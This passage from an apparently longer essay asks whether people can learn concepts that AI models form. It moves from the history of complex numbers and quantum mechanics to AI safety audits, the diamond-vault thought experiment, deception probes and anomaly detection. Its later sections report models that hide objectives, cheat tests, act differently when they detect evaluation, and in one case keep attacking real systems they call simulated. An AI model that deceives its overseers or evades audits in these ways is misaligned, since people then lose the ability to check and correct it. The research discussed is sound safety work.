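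A picture made √−1 much less mysterious. In it, the ordinary numbers lie on a horizontal line, and i, the modern name for √−1, is one unit above zero. Multiplying a number by −1 rotates it half a turn around zero, and multiplying by i rotates it a quarter turn. Two quarter turns make a half turn, so i × i = −1. In general, to multiply two complex numbers, we multiply their distances from zero and add their angles. The network that learned to add modulo 113 combined angles in the same way.

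On the complex plane, Bombelli's 2 + i is two units across and one up, at an angle of 26.6 degrees. Cubing it triples the angle to 79.7 degrees and cubes the distance from the origin (2.24 becomes 11.2), which gives 2 + 11i, or 2 + √−121. The cube root of 2 − √−121 that Bombelli used, 2 − i, is the mirror image of 2 + i below the horizontal axis. The heights of the two points cancel, so their sum must be a real number. Anyone who knows the picture can see this without working out the cube roots.

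Caspar Wessel, a Norwegian surveyor, presented the idea of picturing complex numbers as points on a plane in 1797, but according to Merino, his paper was in Danish and nobody noticed it until 1897. Jean-Robert Argand, a Paris bookkeeper, described the same idea in an 1806 pamphlet but left his name off the title page. It became widely accepted only after Gauss published it in 1831. William Rowan Hamilton and Augustin-Louis Cauchy then defined complex numbers rigorously. Kleiner points out that mathematicians first used complex numbers, then developed an intuition for them, and only later justified them logically.

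Wessel's picture of complex numbers as points on a plane came 252 years after Cardano's problem, and it took another 34 years to catch on. Engineering students now learn it in a few lessons and use it to analyse electric circuits. The long delay is therefore poor evidence that the concept is hard to learn, because people first had to find the right picture and then hear about it. Gauss also blamed the terminology, and thought there would have been little confusion if people had called 1, −1 and √−1 the direct, inverse and lateral units.

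### Quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics also began with rules that worked. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg found a way to calculate what physicists observe, such as the frequencies and brightness of the light that atoms emit, but his theory gave no picture of the atom. It used matrices, tables of numbers with their own multiplication rules, which most physicists had never worked with. The following year Erwin Schrödinger published a version based on waves, whose equations physicists already knew.

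Schrödinger argued that only a theory people could visualise in space and time would give real understanding. Heisenberg called this "trash" in a letter to Wolfgang Pauli, quoted in MacTutor's *Wave versus matrix mechanics*. Pauli thought matrices would become just as intelligible once physicists were used to them, according to *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (Luo, 2023).

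Pauli seems to have been closer to the truth. The wave for two particles needs six dimensions, so nobody can picture it as a ripple in ordinary space. Physicists now learn a combination of the two theories and become comfortable with it mainly through practice.

### Seeing consequences without calculating

The philosopher Henk de Regt used this dispute to work out what it takes to understand a theory. He considers a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. For example, a physicist knows that trapping an electron in a smaller crystal shortens its wave, and that a shorter wave means more energy. She can therefore predict, before calculating any colours, that smaller crystals will glow bluer. A student who can only solve the equations would get each colour right but might not predict the trend.

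Whether a theory is intelligible depends on people's skills as well as on the theory. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, conclude that a theory can become intelligible over time without changing. In *Space-time Visualisation and the Intelligibility of Physical Theories*, de Regt adds that pictures are useful for this but not necessary.

This is a good test for concepts taken from a network, because it rules out people who can only look up answers, as a chess player does in an endgame table. But a person can also see the consequences of a false theory. The researcher who labelled a feature "deadlines" easily derived consequences from her label, but most of them were wrong. De Regt also requires consistency and agreement with observation, but a reviewer of his 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, doubts in Notre Dame Philosophical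 Reviews that these requirements are enough to exclude convenient made-up stories.

Physicists meet de Regt's criterion for quantum mechanics, yet many agree with Richard Feynman's remark from the 1960s that nobody really understands it. De Regt attributes the remark to the trouble even experts have in seeing how the world could be the way the theory describes, rather than to a problem with the theory itself. Luo objects that, by de Regt's definitions, physicists understand both the theory and quantum phenomena. If so, it is unclear what the competing interpretations of quantum mechanics are trying to achieve.

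Those interpretations are still in dispute. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports a 2025 survey by the journal *Nature* of more than 1,100 researchers, mostly physicists. The Copenhagen interpretation was the most popular, with 36 per cent support. Only 24 per cent of respondents thought their favourite interpretation was correct. They would all do the same calculations, but when asked whether an unobserved electron goes through both of two slits in a screen, 31 per cent said yes, 14 per cent said no, and 48 per cent called the question meaningless.

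After a century of practice, physicists therefore know how to use the theory well, but they do not agree about what it means. The first kind of understanding could be enough to predict a network's behaviour, but people who hope to learn from the network what the world is like might also want the second, which they might never get.

New notation has let more people learn the usable part. *High schoolers excel at Oxford quantum course using pictorial mathematics* (2025) describes a course that taught quantum theory to 54 British school students using diagrams instead of the usual algebra. On an exam of graduate-level questions, 82 per cent passed and 48 per cent earned a distinction. The organisers picked the students at random from 734 volunteers, who were probably keener than average. Even so, few people would have expected such results from students without advanced mathematics.

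### Ideas that need new categories

Learning that a whale isn't a fish changes our concept of a whale, whereas learning that it can live for a century only adds a fact to that concept. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, summarise several accounts of why changing a concept is harder. The psychologist Susan Carey describes the change as splitting some concepts and merging others. Children have to separate weight from density, for instance, and put the sun in the same category as the stars. Michelene Chi describes it as moving a concept to a different branch of a person's ontology. Students tend to think of heat as a substance that flows into things and gets trapped there, and they have to reclassify it as a process.

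If a model's concept requires this kind of change, a new word and a definition will not be enough, because the learner will fit the word into her old categories. Ordinary teaching often fails for the same reason. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, collected results from 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students. The students took a multiple-choice test of Newton's mechanics, which asks for concepts more than calculations, before and after the course. For each course, Hake calculated the share of the possible improvement that the class achieved:

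g = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

The 14 courses that relied on lectures and standard exercises had an average gain of 0.23. In the other 48, students worked through problems actively and got immediate feedback from classmates or teachers, and the average gain was 0.48. A class that started at 40 per cent would finish at about 54 per cent with the first kind of teaching and 69 per cent with the second.

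Hake asked teachers to send in their results, and he acknowledges that teachers with disappointing results were less likely to respond, so we can't use the figures to judge how well the average course works. They show that a change of teaching can make a large difference. If a class fails to grasp a concept after a term of lectures, that is therefore only weak evidence that the students can't understand it. But no course reached a gain of 0.7, even though physicists had been teaching these ideas for centuries.

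### Old intuitions in trained people

Even people who have learned a scientific concept may keep the intuition it was meant to replace. Bonar's *Science Fact or Fiction* describes an experiment that Shtulman and Valcarcel published in 2012 on 150 undergraduates who had taken several college courses in science and mathematics. The students judged 200 statements true or false as quickly as they could. Intuition and science agree on half of the statements, such as "the moon revolves around the Earth", and conflict on the other half, such as "the Earth revolves around the sun". Students were slower and less accurate when the two conflicted, in all ten subject areas tested, from fractions to evolution.

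The delay is short. In the 2011 version of the experiment, with 65 students, the average time rose from 3.3 to 3.8 seconds. Accuracy changed more, especially in mechanics, where it fell from 78 to 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

Scientists show the effect too. Shtulman and Harrington (2016) tested ten science professors in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*. The professors took 0.46 seconds longer over counterintuitive statements than over intuitive ones and were 9 percentage points less accurate on them. For older adults who weren't professors, the accuracy gap was 20 points. The sample of professors was small, and most of the statements were outside each professor's field. In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, Shtulman and Young (2024) gave 138 students a tutorial that corrected common misconceptions. The tutorial improved their accuracy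 on counterintuitive statements but not their speed.

Someone who had learned a model's strange concept might slip back to the nearest familiar one when working quickly through thousands of cases. But this problem arises only where people already have a competing intuition. Nobody grows up with an intuition about how to add numbers modulo 113, so a concept used for that could be easier to learn than Newton's mechanics, even if it looks much stranger.

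### What the historical record leaves out

Both cases encourage optimism. In 1673 Christiaan Huygens, one of the best mathematicians of the seventeenth century, told Leibniz that a sum of two such roots contained something "incomprehensible to me". Students now do such sums for homework. Even an expert's judgement that an idea is incomprehensible may hold only until somebody finds a better notation.

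The trouble with this argument is that the history of science contains only concepts that people discovered. Suppose one historian believes that people can reach all useful concepts and another that they can reach only half. Both would expect to find only concepts that people reached, so reading more history would never settle their disagreement. The historical record would probably also omit any concept that one person grasped but could not teach.

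Unsolved problems are the closest thing to a record of failures to understand, and philosophers who believe in cognitive closure rely on them. But a problem may stay unsolved because it needs a concept beyond human reach or because nobody has yet thought of the right one, and an observer cannot tell which.

The historical record may also understate people's ability to understand new concepts. Discoverers have to reach a new concept from the ones they already have, usually by steps that each seem worth taking. Bombelli persevered with his "wild thought" partly because he already knew that the answer to his equation was 4. People might never discover a concept that no such steps lead to, yet they might easily learn it from a teacher who already had it.

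### A model as the teacher

Concepts from AlphaZero are among the first that researchers have taught to people even though no person discovered them. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that all four grandmasters in the study played better than their baseline after studying examples of the concepts.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* tested chess grandmasters on only some of AlphaZero's concepts. It looked only for concepts that match simple directions in the network's activity, kept only those that could be taught to another AI program, and gave the grandmasters a fixed amount of time to learn them. The result shows that people can learn some concepts that no person had found, but it doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts they could learn.

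In the AlphaZero work, the researchers did the teaching by choosing the concepts and the examples. A model that taught its own concepts would need to find a notation or picture that lets people see consequences without calculating, as Wessel's did. It would also need to work out which of the learner's existing ideas were getting in the way and set exercises that exposed them. Its lessons would have to match what it does, and we can't assume they would, because Claude gave a false account of how it adds.

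In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter argues that people should build separate AI systems to explain the discoveries that other AI systems make. He fears that discoveries nobody can interpret will go unused. That seems too strong, because his own example, the diabetes drug metformin, has been used for about 70 years even though scientists still don't fully know how it works. Engineers and physicists also used complex numbers and quantum mechanics before they understood them. The more likely danger is that people will use such discoveries without ever coming to understand them.

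A teaching model could also provide evidence that history can't. It could invent many notations for one concept, teach each to a different group, and use Hake's measure to compare how much each group improved at judging new cases unaided. It might try hundreds of pictures in a year, while mathematicians waited two and a half centuries for someone to think of the right one. If people's gains stayed near zero with every notation, while other models learned the concept easily from the same lessons, researchers would have a well-documented case of a useful concept that people had tried and failed to grasp.

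## What safety strategies need people to understand

People may end up using discoveries they can't understand, which would hurt some safety plans more than others. Microscope AI, in which people study a model's internals instead of letting it act, works only if people can understand what the model has learned. An audit has the narrower purpose of finding out whether a model deceives its users, pursues a goal its developers didn't intend, or recognises when someone is testing it. Auditors might do this while understanding very little of what the model has learned about proteins or prime numbers.

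In 2019, Olah listed four ways interpretability could make AI safer. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* gives them in his order of importance, with audits first and microscopes last. An audit would let developers inspect a model before release and discard it if it had learned something dangerous.

### What a microscope loses

If a concept only lacks a name, people lose very little. Somebody has to find the concept and work out how to teach it, as researchers did with AlphaZero's chess concepts. After that, people can reason with it themselves.

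When a network's concepts are hard to learn, people must either spend a long time learning them or use simpler versions that are less accurate. Suppose a network has 10,000 useful concepts about disease, and a specialist needs a year to master each one. Two hundred specialists would need 50 years to cover them all, and each would know only 50, so nobody could use concepts that make sense only in combinations of more than 50. As an example of the lost accuracy, people using a rule they can remember might identify 70 of every 100 contaminated wells in a district where a network identifies 90. The 20 wells that only the network identifies might all sit on one rare kind of rock, so people using the rule would keep missing them.

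If people can't understand a concept, they can still locate it in the network and use the network's predictions. But they can't combine the concept with their other knowledge, and they may not notice when it stops applying. They then have to trust the model's answers, which the microscope was supposed to make unnecessary.

A rival who let the model act would avoid all these losses, so microscopes become less competitive as concepts get harder to understand. Hubinger suggests that the largest group of AI developers might still rely on microscopes for quite some time if it had very good tools and a strong lead. That lead would have to outlast the years of study.

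### Substitutes for understanding

A simplified summary of a network may be good enough for many purposes, and researchers can measure its errors by comparing it with the network on new cases. But a low average error can be misleading. A summary of a flood model could agree with the model on 99 per cent of days and still fail on the one day when a town needs a warning.

People can also use a finding without understanding it, if they can test the result. A clinical trial could show that a new molecule lowers blood sugar even if nobody knew why a network had proposed it. But the trial would measure only the effects researchers chose to look for. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large networks to make predictions. People might then know nothing about those networks except that they predict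 well.

An AI could also read the model and explain it to people, as Hubinger suggested. Several proposals would train AI assistants only on tasks that people can keep splitting until a person can judge each part directly. This seems promising for a long argument made of simple steps, but less so for a concept that combines many variables, if the parts mean nothing on their own.

Training an AI to explain its predictions may also be expensive. Christiano and colleagues think it very plausible that an AI that could explain why a protein folds in a certain way would cost much more to train than one that only predicted the fold. Developers in a hurry might train only the predictor.

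The larger problem is whether people can trust the assistant. A weaker assistant may miss the same concepts that people miss. A stronger one might understand them, but people would then need a reason to believe its explanations, and reading its internals would raise the original problem again. People could instead trust only what they can check. With the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians relied on independent proof checkers rather than on Claude. Similarly, researchers can test an explanation of a feature by using it to predict the feature's activity and effects. This catches false explanations, such as the invented details that natural language autoencoders produce, but it doesn't show whether the assistant has left out an important feature.

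### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues use a thought experiment to show why it's hard to get even one simple fact out of a model. An AI controls a vault that protects a diamond. Its predictor takes a camera's current view and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The AI searches through many plans and carries out the one whose predicted pictures look best to people.

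Many of these plans are too complicated for a person to follow. Some keep the diamond safe, while others end with the camera showing a diamond that is no longer there. The predictor seems to have information about the difference, because predicting the picture correctly requires modeling what happens in the vault.

The owners therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal activity. They train it on simple cases where they are certain of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator infers what the predictor's activity implies about the diamond and puts that into human terms. For instance, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator can check whether there is a diamond at any of them. The human simulator predicts what a person who saw the video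 would believe.

Both reporters answer the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?":

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief openly takes it | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect copy | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training cases are all like the first two, so both reporters get perfect scores and the owners can't tell which one they have. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator scores higher, because it copies their mistakes.

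Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a general version of this result. They assume that the people or programs that score the answers make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. An honest model and one that predicts the scorer's opinion then do equally well in training. A training method that chooses models only by their performance in training could produce either, so it can't guarantee honesty. The theorem doesn't give the probability of a bad outcome or rule out methods that use a model's internals.

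Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and the people divide the world into the same variables, so the difficulty exists even if the model has no alien concepts.

Alien concepts would make this problem worse. Christiano and colleagues considered favouring the direct translator by penalising complicated reporters. The human simulator needs a model of how a person thinks, whereas the translator only needs to define a few human concepts, such as "diamond", in the predictor's terms. If the predictor's concepts are close to ours, the translator should be simpler, so the penalty should favour it. But if the predictor represents the world in terms of atoms or fields, the definition of a diamond becomes much longer, while the model of a person stays the same size. If the gap is large enough, the penalty would favour the human simulator.

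They found problems with several other penalties too, though they thought that limiting the reporter's computation might work with the right training data. They also doubted that real differences between the model's concepts and people's would be as tidy as the difference between atoms and objects. They worried most about a messy mismatch, in which people might not recognise the model's distinctions as abstractions at all. In 2021 they couldn't say whether matching the two sets of concepts made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty.

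### Why an audit might need less

The vault also illustrates the best argument for audits. If an honest reporter answers that the diamond is gone, the owners can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work. Christiano and colleagues argue that honest answers to clear, concrete questions like this may be enough to deploy a powerful AI safely.

Deception may be an easier target than most concepts because it is about people. A model that deliberately misleads someone has to represent, in some form, what that person will believe and how that belief differs from the facts, and a model that seeks approval has to represent what people like. Models learn about both largely from human writing, and people know the subject well. The conditions for a shared natural latent are therefore more likely to hold for deception than for protein folding.

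Auditors may also need only a reliable signal. Doctors can detect a disease from the level of a substance in the blood before anyone knows why that level rises. Developers can likewise train a probe on honest and deceptive answers, even if they can't explain how the model represents lying.

*Some thoughts on human abstractions* uses the concept of a tree to give a reason for caution. A model trained on human text has a strong incentive to learn which things people will call trees, including fakes good enough to fool them, because this helps it predict what they write. It has much less incentive to learn what people would call a tree after unlimited study of biology. Similarly, a probe trained on statements that people recognise as lies might detect what looks deceptive to people and miss a lie that nobody would notice.

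Asking the model for the real answer may not help. The post compares this to asking a person beside a computer that simulates a room molecule by molecule. The person may know exactly what you want to find out, but still has to find it among the molecules. The author hopes that some concepts are universal enough to make translation easy, but expects the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as models become more capable.

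### Audit games

In an audit game, one team gives a model a hidden flaw and another tries to find it. Olah's group at OpenAI used such games to measure its progress. In Hubinger's example, one researcher changes an image network so that it labels pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles. A second researcher has to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

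In 2025, Anthropic ran a version in which teams looked for a language model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Three of the four teams found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. But those teams could also question the model and search its training data, so the result doesn't show how much those tools contributed. The objective was also easy to state in English, so finding it didn't require understanding an unfamiliar concept.

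Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger, repeatable test. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

The investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58 per cent. It used another AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue, and did not look inside the model.

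Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points, partly because the extra information distracted the investigator.

Readable labels can help an investigator discover how a model behaves, but they don't guarantee it. One model was sceptical about laws to regulate AI, and an investigator using conversation alone discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. When it also had features from a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8 of 16, because features about AI governance led it to ask the right questions. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the known tests. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive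 programming problems, which were closely related to the cheating, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

In the second failure, the investigator had a relevant clue but didn't form the right hypothesis, though a more capable investigator might have. Alien concepts weren't the problem, since anyone could understand the features' labels. These models may also be unusually easy to audit, because their developers deliberately added one specific behaviour. A bad tendency that developed gradually during ordinary training could be spread more widely through the network.

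### Probes for deception

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) points out that a probe can indicate whether a model has a bad objective but not what the objective is. A positive result could be enough to delay a release, but developers would need to know more to fix the problem.

It is harder to know whether a probe still works in situations unlike its training examples. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on cases in which the model Llama 3.1 8B played a deceptive role, then tested it on other kinds of deception. They scored the probe by the chance that it ranks a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, so guessing would get 0.5.

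The probe scored 0.71 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.61 on deliberate underperformance. Probes trained directly on those situations scored 0.94 and 0.87. The model's activity therefore contained the information needed to detect both behaviors, but the original probe had learned a signal that didn't generalize well to them.

These differences greatly affect how many deceptive answers a probe catches. Suppose a probe's outputs for honest and deceptive answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and developers set it to flag 1 per cent of honest answers. A probe with a score of 0.94 would then catch about 43 per cent of deceptive answers, while one with a score of 0.71 would catch only 6 per cent. If one answer in a thousand were deceptive, even the better probe would produce about 23 false alarms for every deceptive answer it caught.

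Yoo and Skapars found that some understanding of the model's activity can make a probe more reliable. They divided the activity into 100 directions. A language model described each direction from examples, then judged whether it encoded something general or only a surface detail of the role-playing cases. A probe restricted to the 19 most general directions scored 0.88 on the insider-trading reports, without any training on them. Under the same assumptions as before, it would catch about 26 per cent of deceptive answers. On deliberate underperformance, the score rose only from 0.61 to 0.66.

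So a detector doesn't strictly need a translation, but even a rough one can help people choose a signal that will work elsewhere. If nobody had been able to describe the most reliable directions, this method would have discarded them.

### Models that recognise a test

An audit is less informative if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Pierucci and colleagues describe experiments in which models took fewer covert actions, such as deliberate rule-breaking, when their written reasoning mentioned that they were being evaluated. Removing that reasoning could increase covert actions. Anthropic reported a similar check on Claude Sonnet 4.5's internals in the model's 2025 system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. When researchers suppressed representations related to being tested, the model sometimes behaved worse.

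These checks look for a familiar concept that may not correspond to a single thing inside the model. Pierucci and colleagues cite evidence that detecting a test, mentioning it and acting on it can vary partly independently. A probe could therefore correctly indicate that the model has detected a test without showing whether this will affect its behaviour.

A 2026 investigation by Anthropic shows how hard it can be to establish what a model believes. Researchers had told several Claude models that they were in simulated cybersecurity exercises with no internet access, but a set-up mistake let the models reach real computer systems. In its reasoning, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the environment as a simulation despite substantial evidence that it was real. When researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, the model didn't reliably stop its attacks. Anthropic warned against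 inferring the model's beliefs from its written reasoning alone. The company's interpretability tests gave only weak evidence that the model's statements sometimes expressed more confidence than its internal state supported, or were inconsistent with that state.

"Believing that something is real" is a very ordinary concept, yet the internal tools couldn't settle the question. Pierucci and colleagues don't treat the case as evidence of an alien concept, and there seems to be no reason to.

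### Dangers that nobody thought to look for

The main argument against understanding only the safety-relevant concepts is that auditors have to know which concepts those are. Pierucci and colleagues point out that safety tests start from dangers people can already describe, such as deception or the pursuit of power. A model's actions might instead depend on some unnamed relation between oversight, available tools, uncertainty and the state of its task. If that relation didn't involve deception, even a perfect deception probe would not detect it.

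Christiano and colleagues give a similar example, in which the vault's AI uses a physical principle that no person knows. Nobody could write a test for that danger in advance, but the owners could still recognise the result, since they know what it means for a diamond to be missing. This weakens the argument, because most harms people fear have familiar outcomes, even if the plans leading to them would be strange.

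Auditors can also look for such concepts without interpreting them, by changing each feature and measuring whether harmful behaviour becomes more common. But this detects only harms they can recognise in the situations they test. The method would be least useful for a plan whose early steps looked harmless and whose bad effects came years later.

Whether a model's concepts of people resemble our own may also depend on how developers train it. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents started with human language and then trained together on a shared task. The agents' messages drifted away from ordinary language but remained useful to them. If future models learn mostly from working with one another, their concepts of trust or permission might drift as well. This is speculative, but such drift would weaken the case for relying on human labels.

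### Reading everything or reading what is useful

If auditors can't tell in advance which concepts matter, they could try to understand them all. Olah thought this was possible. In Hubinger's account, he imagined turning a network into code that people could read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but it would describe the whole network faithfully. Auditors could then check for dangerous behaviour without guessing where to look.

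The work would be enormous. Amodei says Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may have a billion concepts or more. If each of a billion concepts took one person a minute, a thousand people working 2,000 hours a year would need more than eight years. They would then have to work out how the concepts interact. AI systems could do much of this, but people would again have to decide whether to trust those systems.

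Amodei's own goal is less complete. He wants something like a medical scan that would very probably find a wide range of problems, including deception and power-seeking. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Such a scan could miss a rare or strange danger but would still be very useful.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 for a more pragmatic approach in which researchers start from a specific safety problem, try the simplest method that might solve it, and measure progress on tasks with checkable results. He doubts that interpretability alone will reliably rule out deception, and sees it as one safeguard among several.

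The results from audits and probes mostly support Nanda's view. Some methods that need few resources work fairly well without a full account of the model, but none is reliable enough to use alone. These methods also can't show that a model is free of unfamiliar dangers. Full reverse engineering could come closer to showing that, if people ever managed it and could understand the result. The two approaches therefore differ partly in how much assurance they are meant to give.

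### Departures from normal activity

Auditors might also look for unusual internal activity without trying to interpret it. Christiano set out this idea in November 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Researchers would record how a model works in a large set of trusted cases, then raise an alarm whenever the model produced a familiar output in an unfamiliar way.

In the vault example, the trusted cases would be those where the camera shows a diamond because one is there. If a new plan leads the predictor to expect the same picture for a different reason, the predictor's internal activity should also differ. The owners could reject the plan without translating any of that activity. In principle, the method could therefore detect a danger that involves a concept humans can't grasp.

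Its weakness is that unusual activity isn't necessarily dangerous. A new lock or a power cut could also set off the alarm, and the owners would need some understanding of the cause to tell these cases from dangerous ones. The vault's owners could reject every unusual plan, but a company using a model for scientific research couldn't, because the unusual cases might include the discoveries it was hoping for.

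The method also relies on the trusted cases being safe. If a model already had a bad goal when researchers recorded its normal activity, that goal would be part of what they counted as normal.
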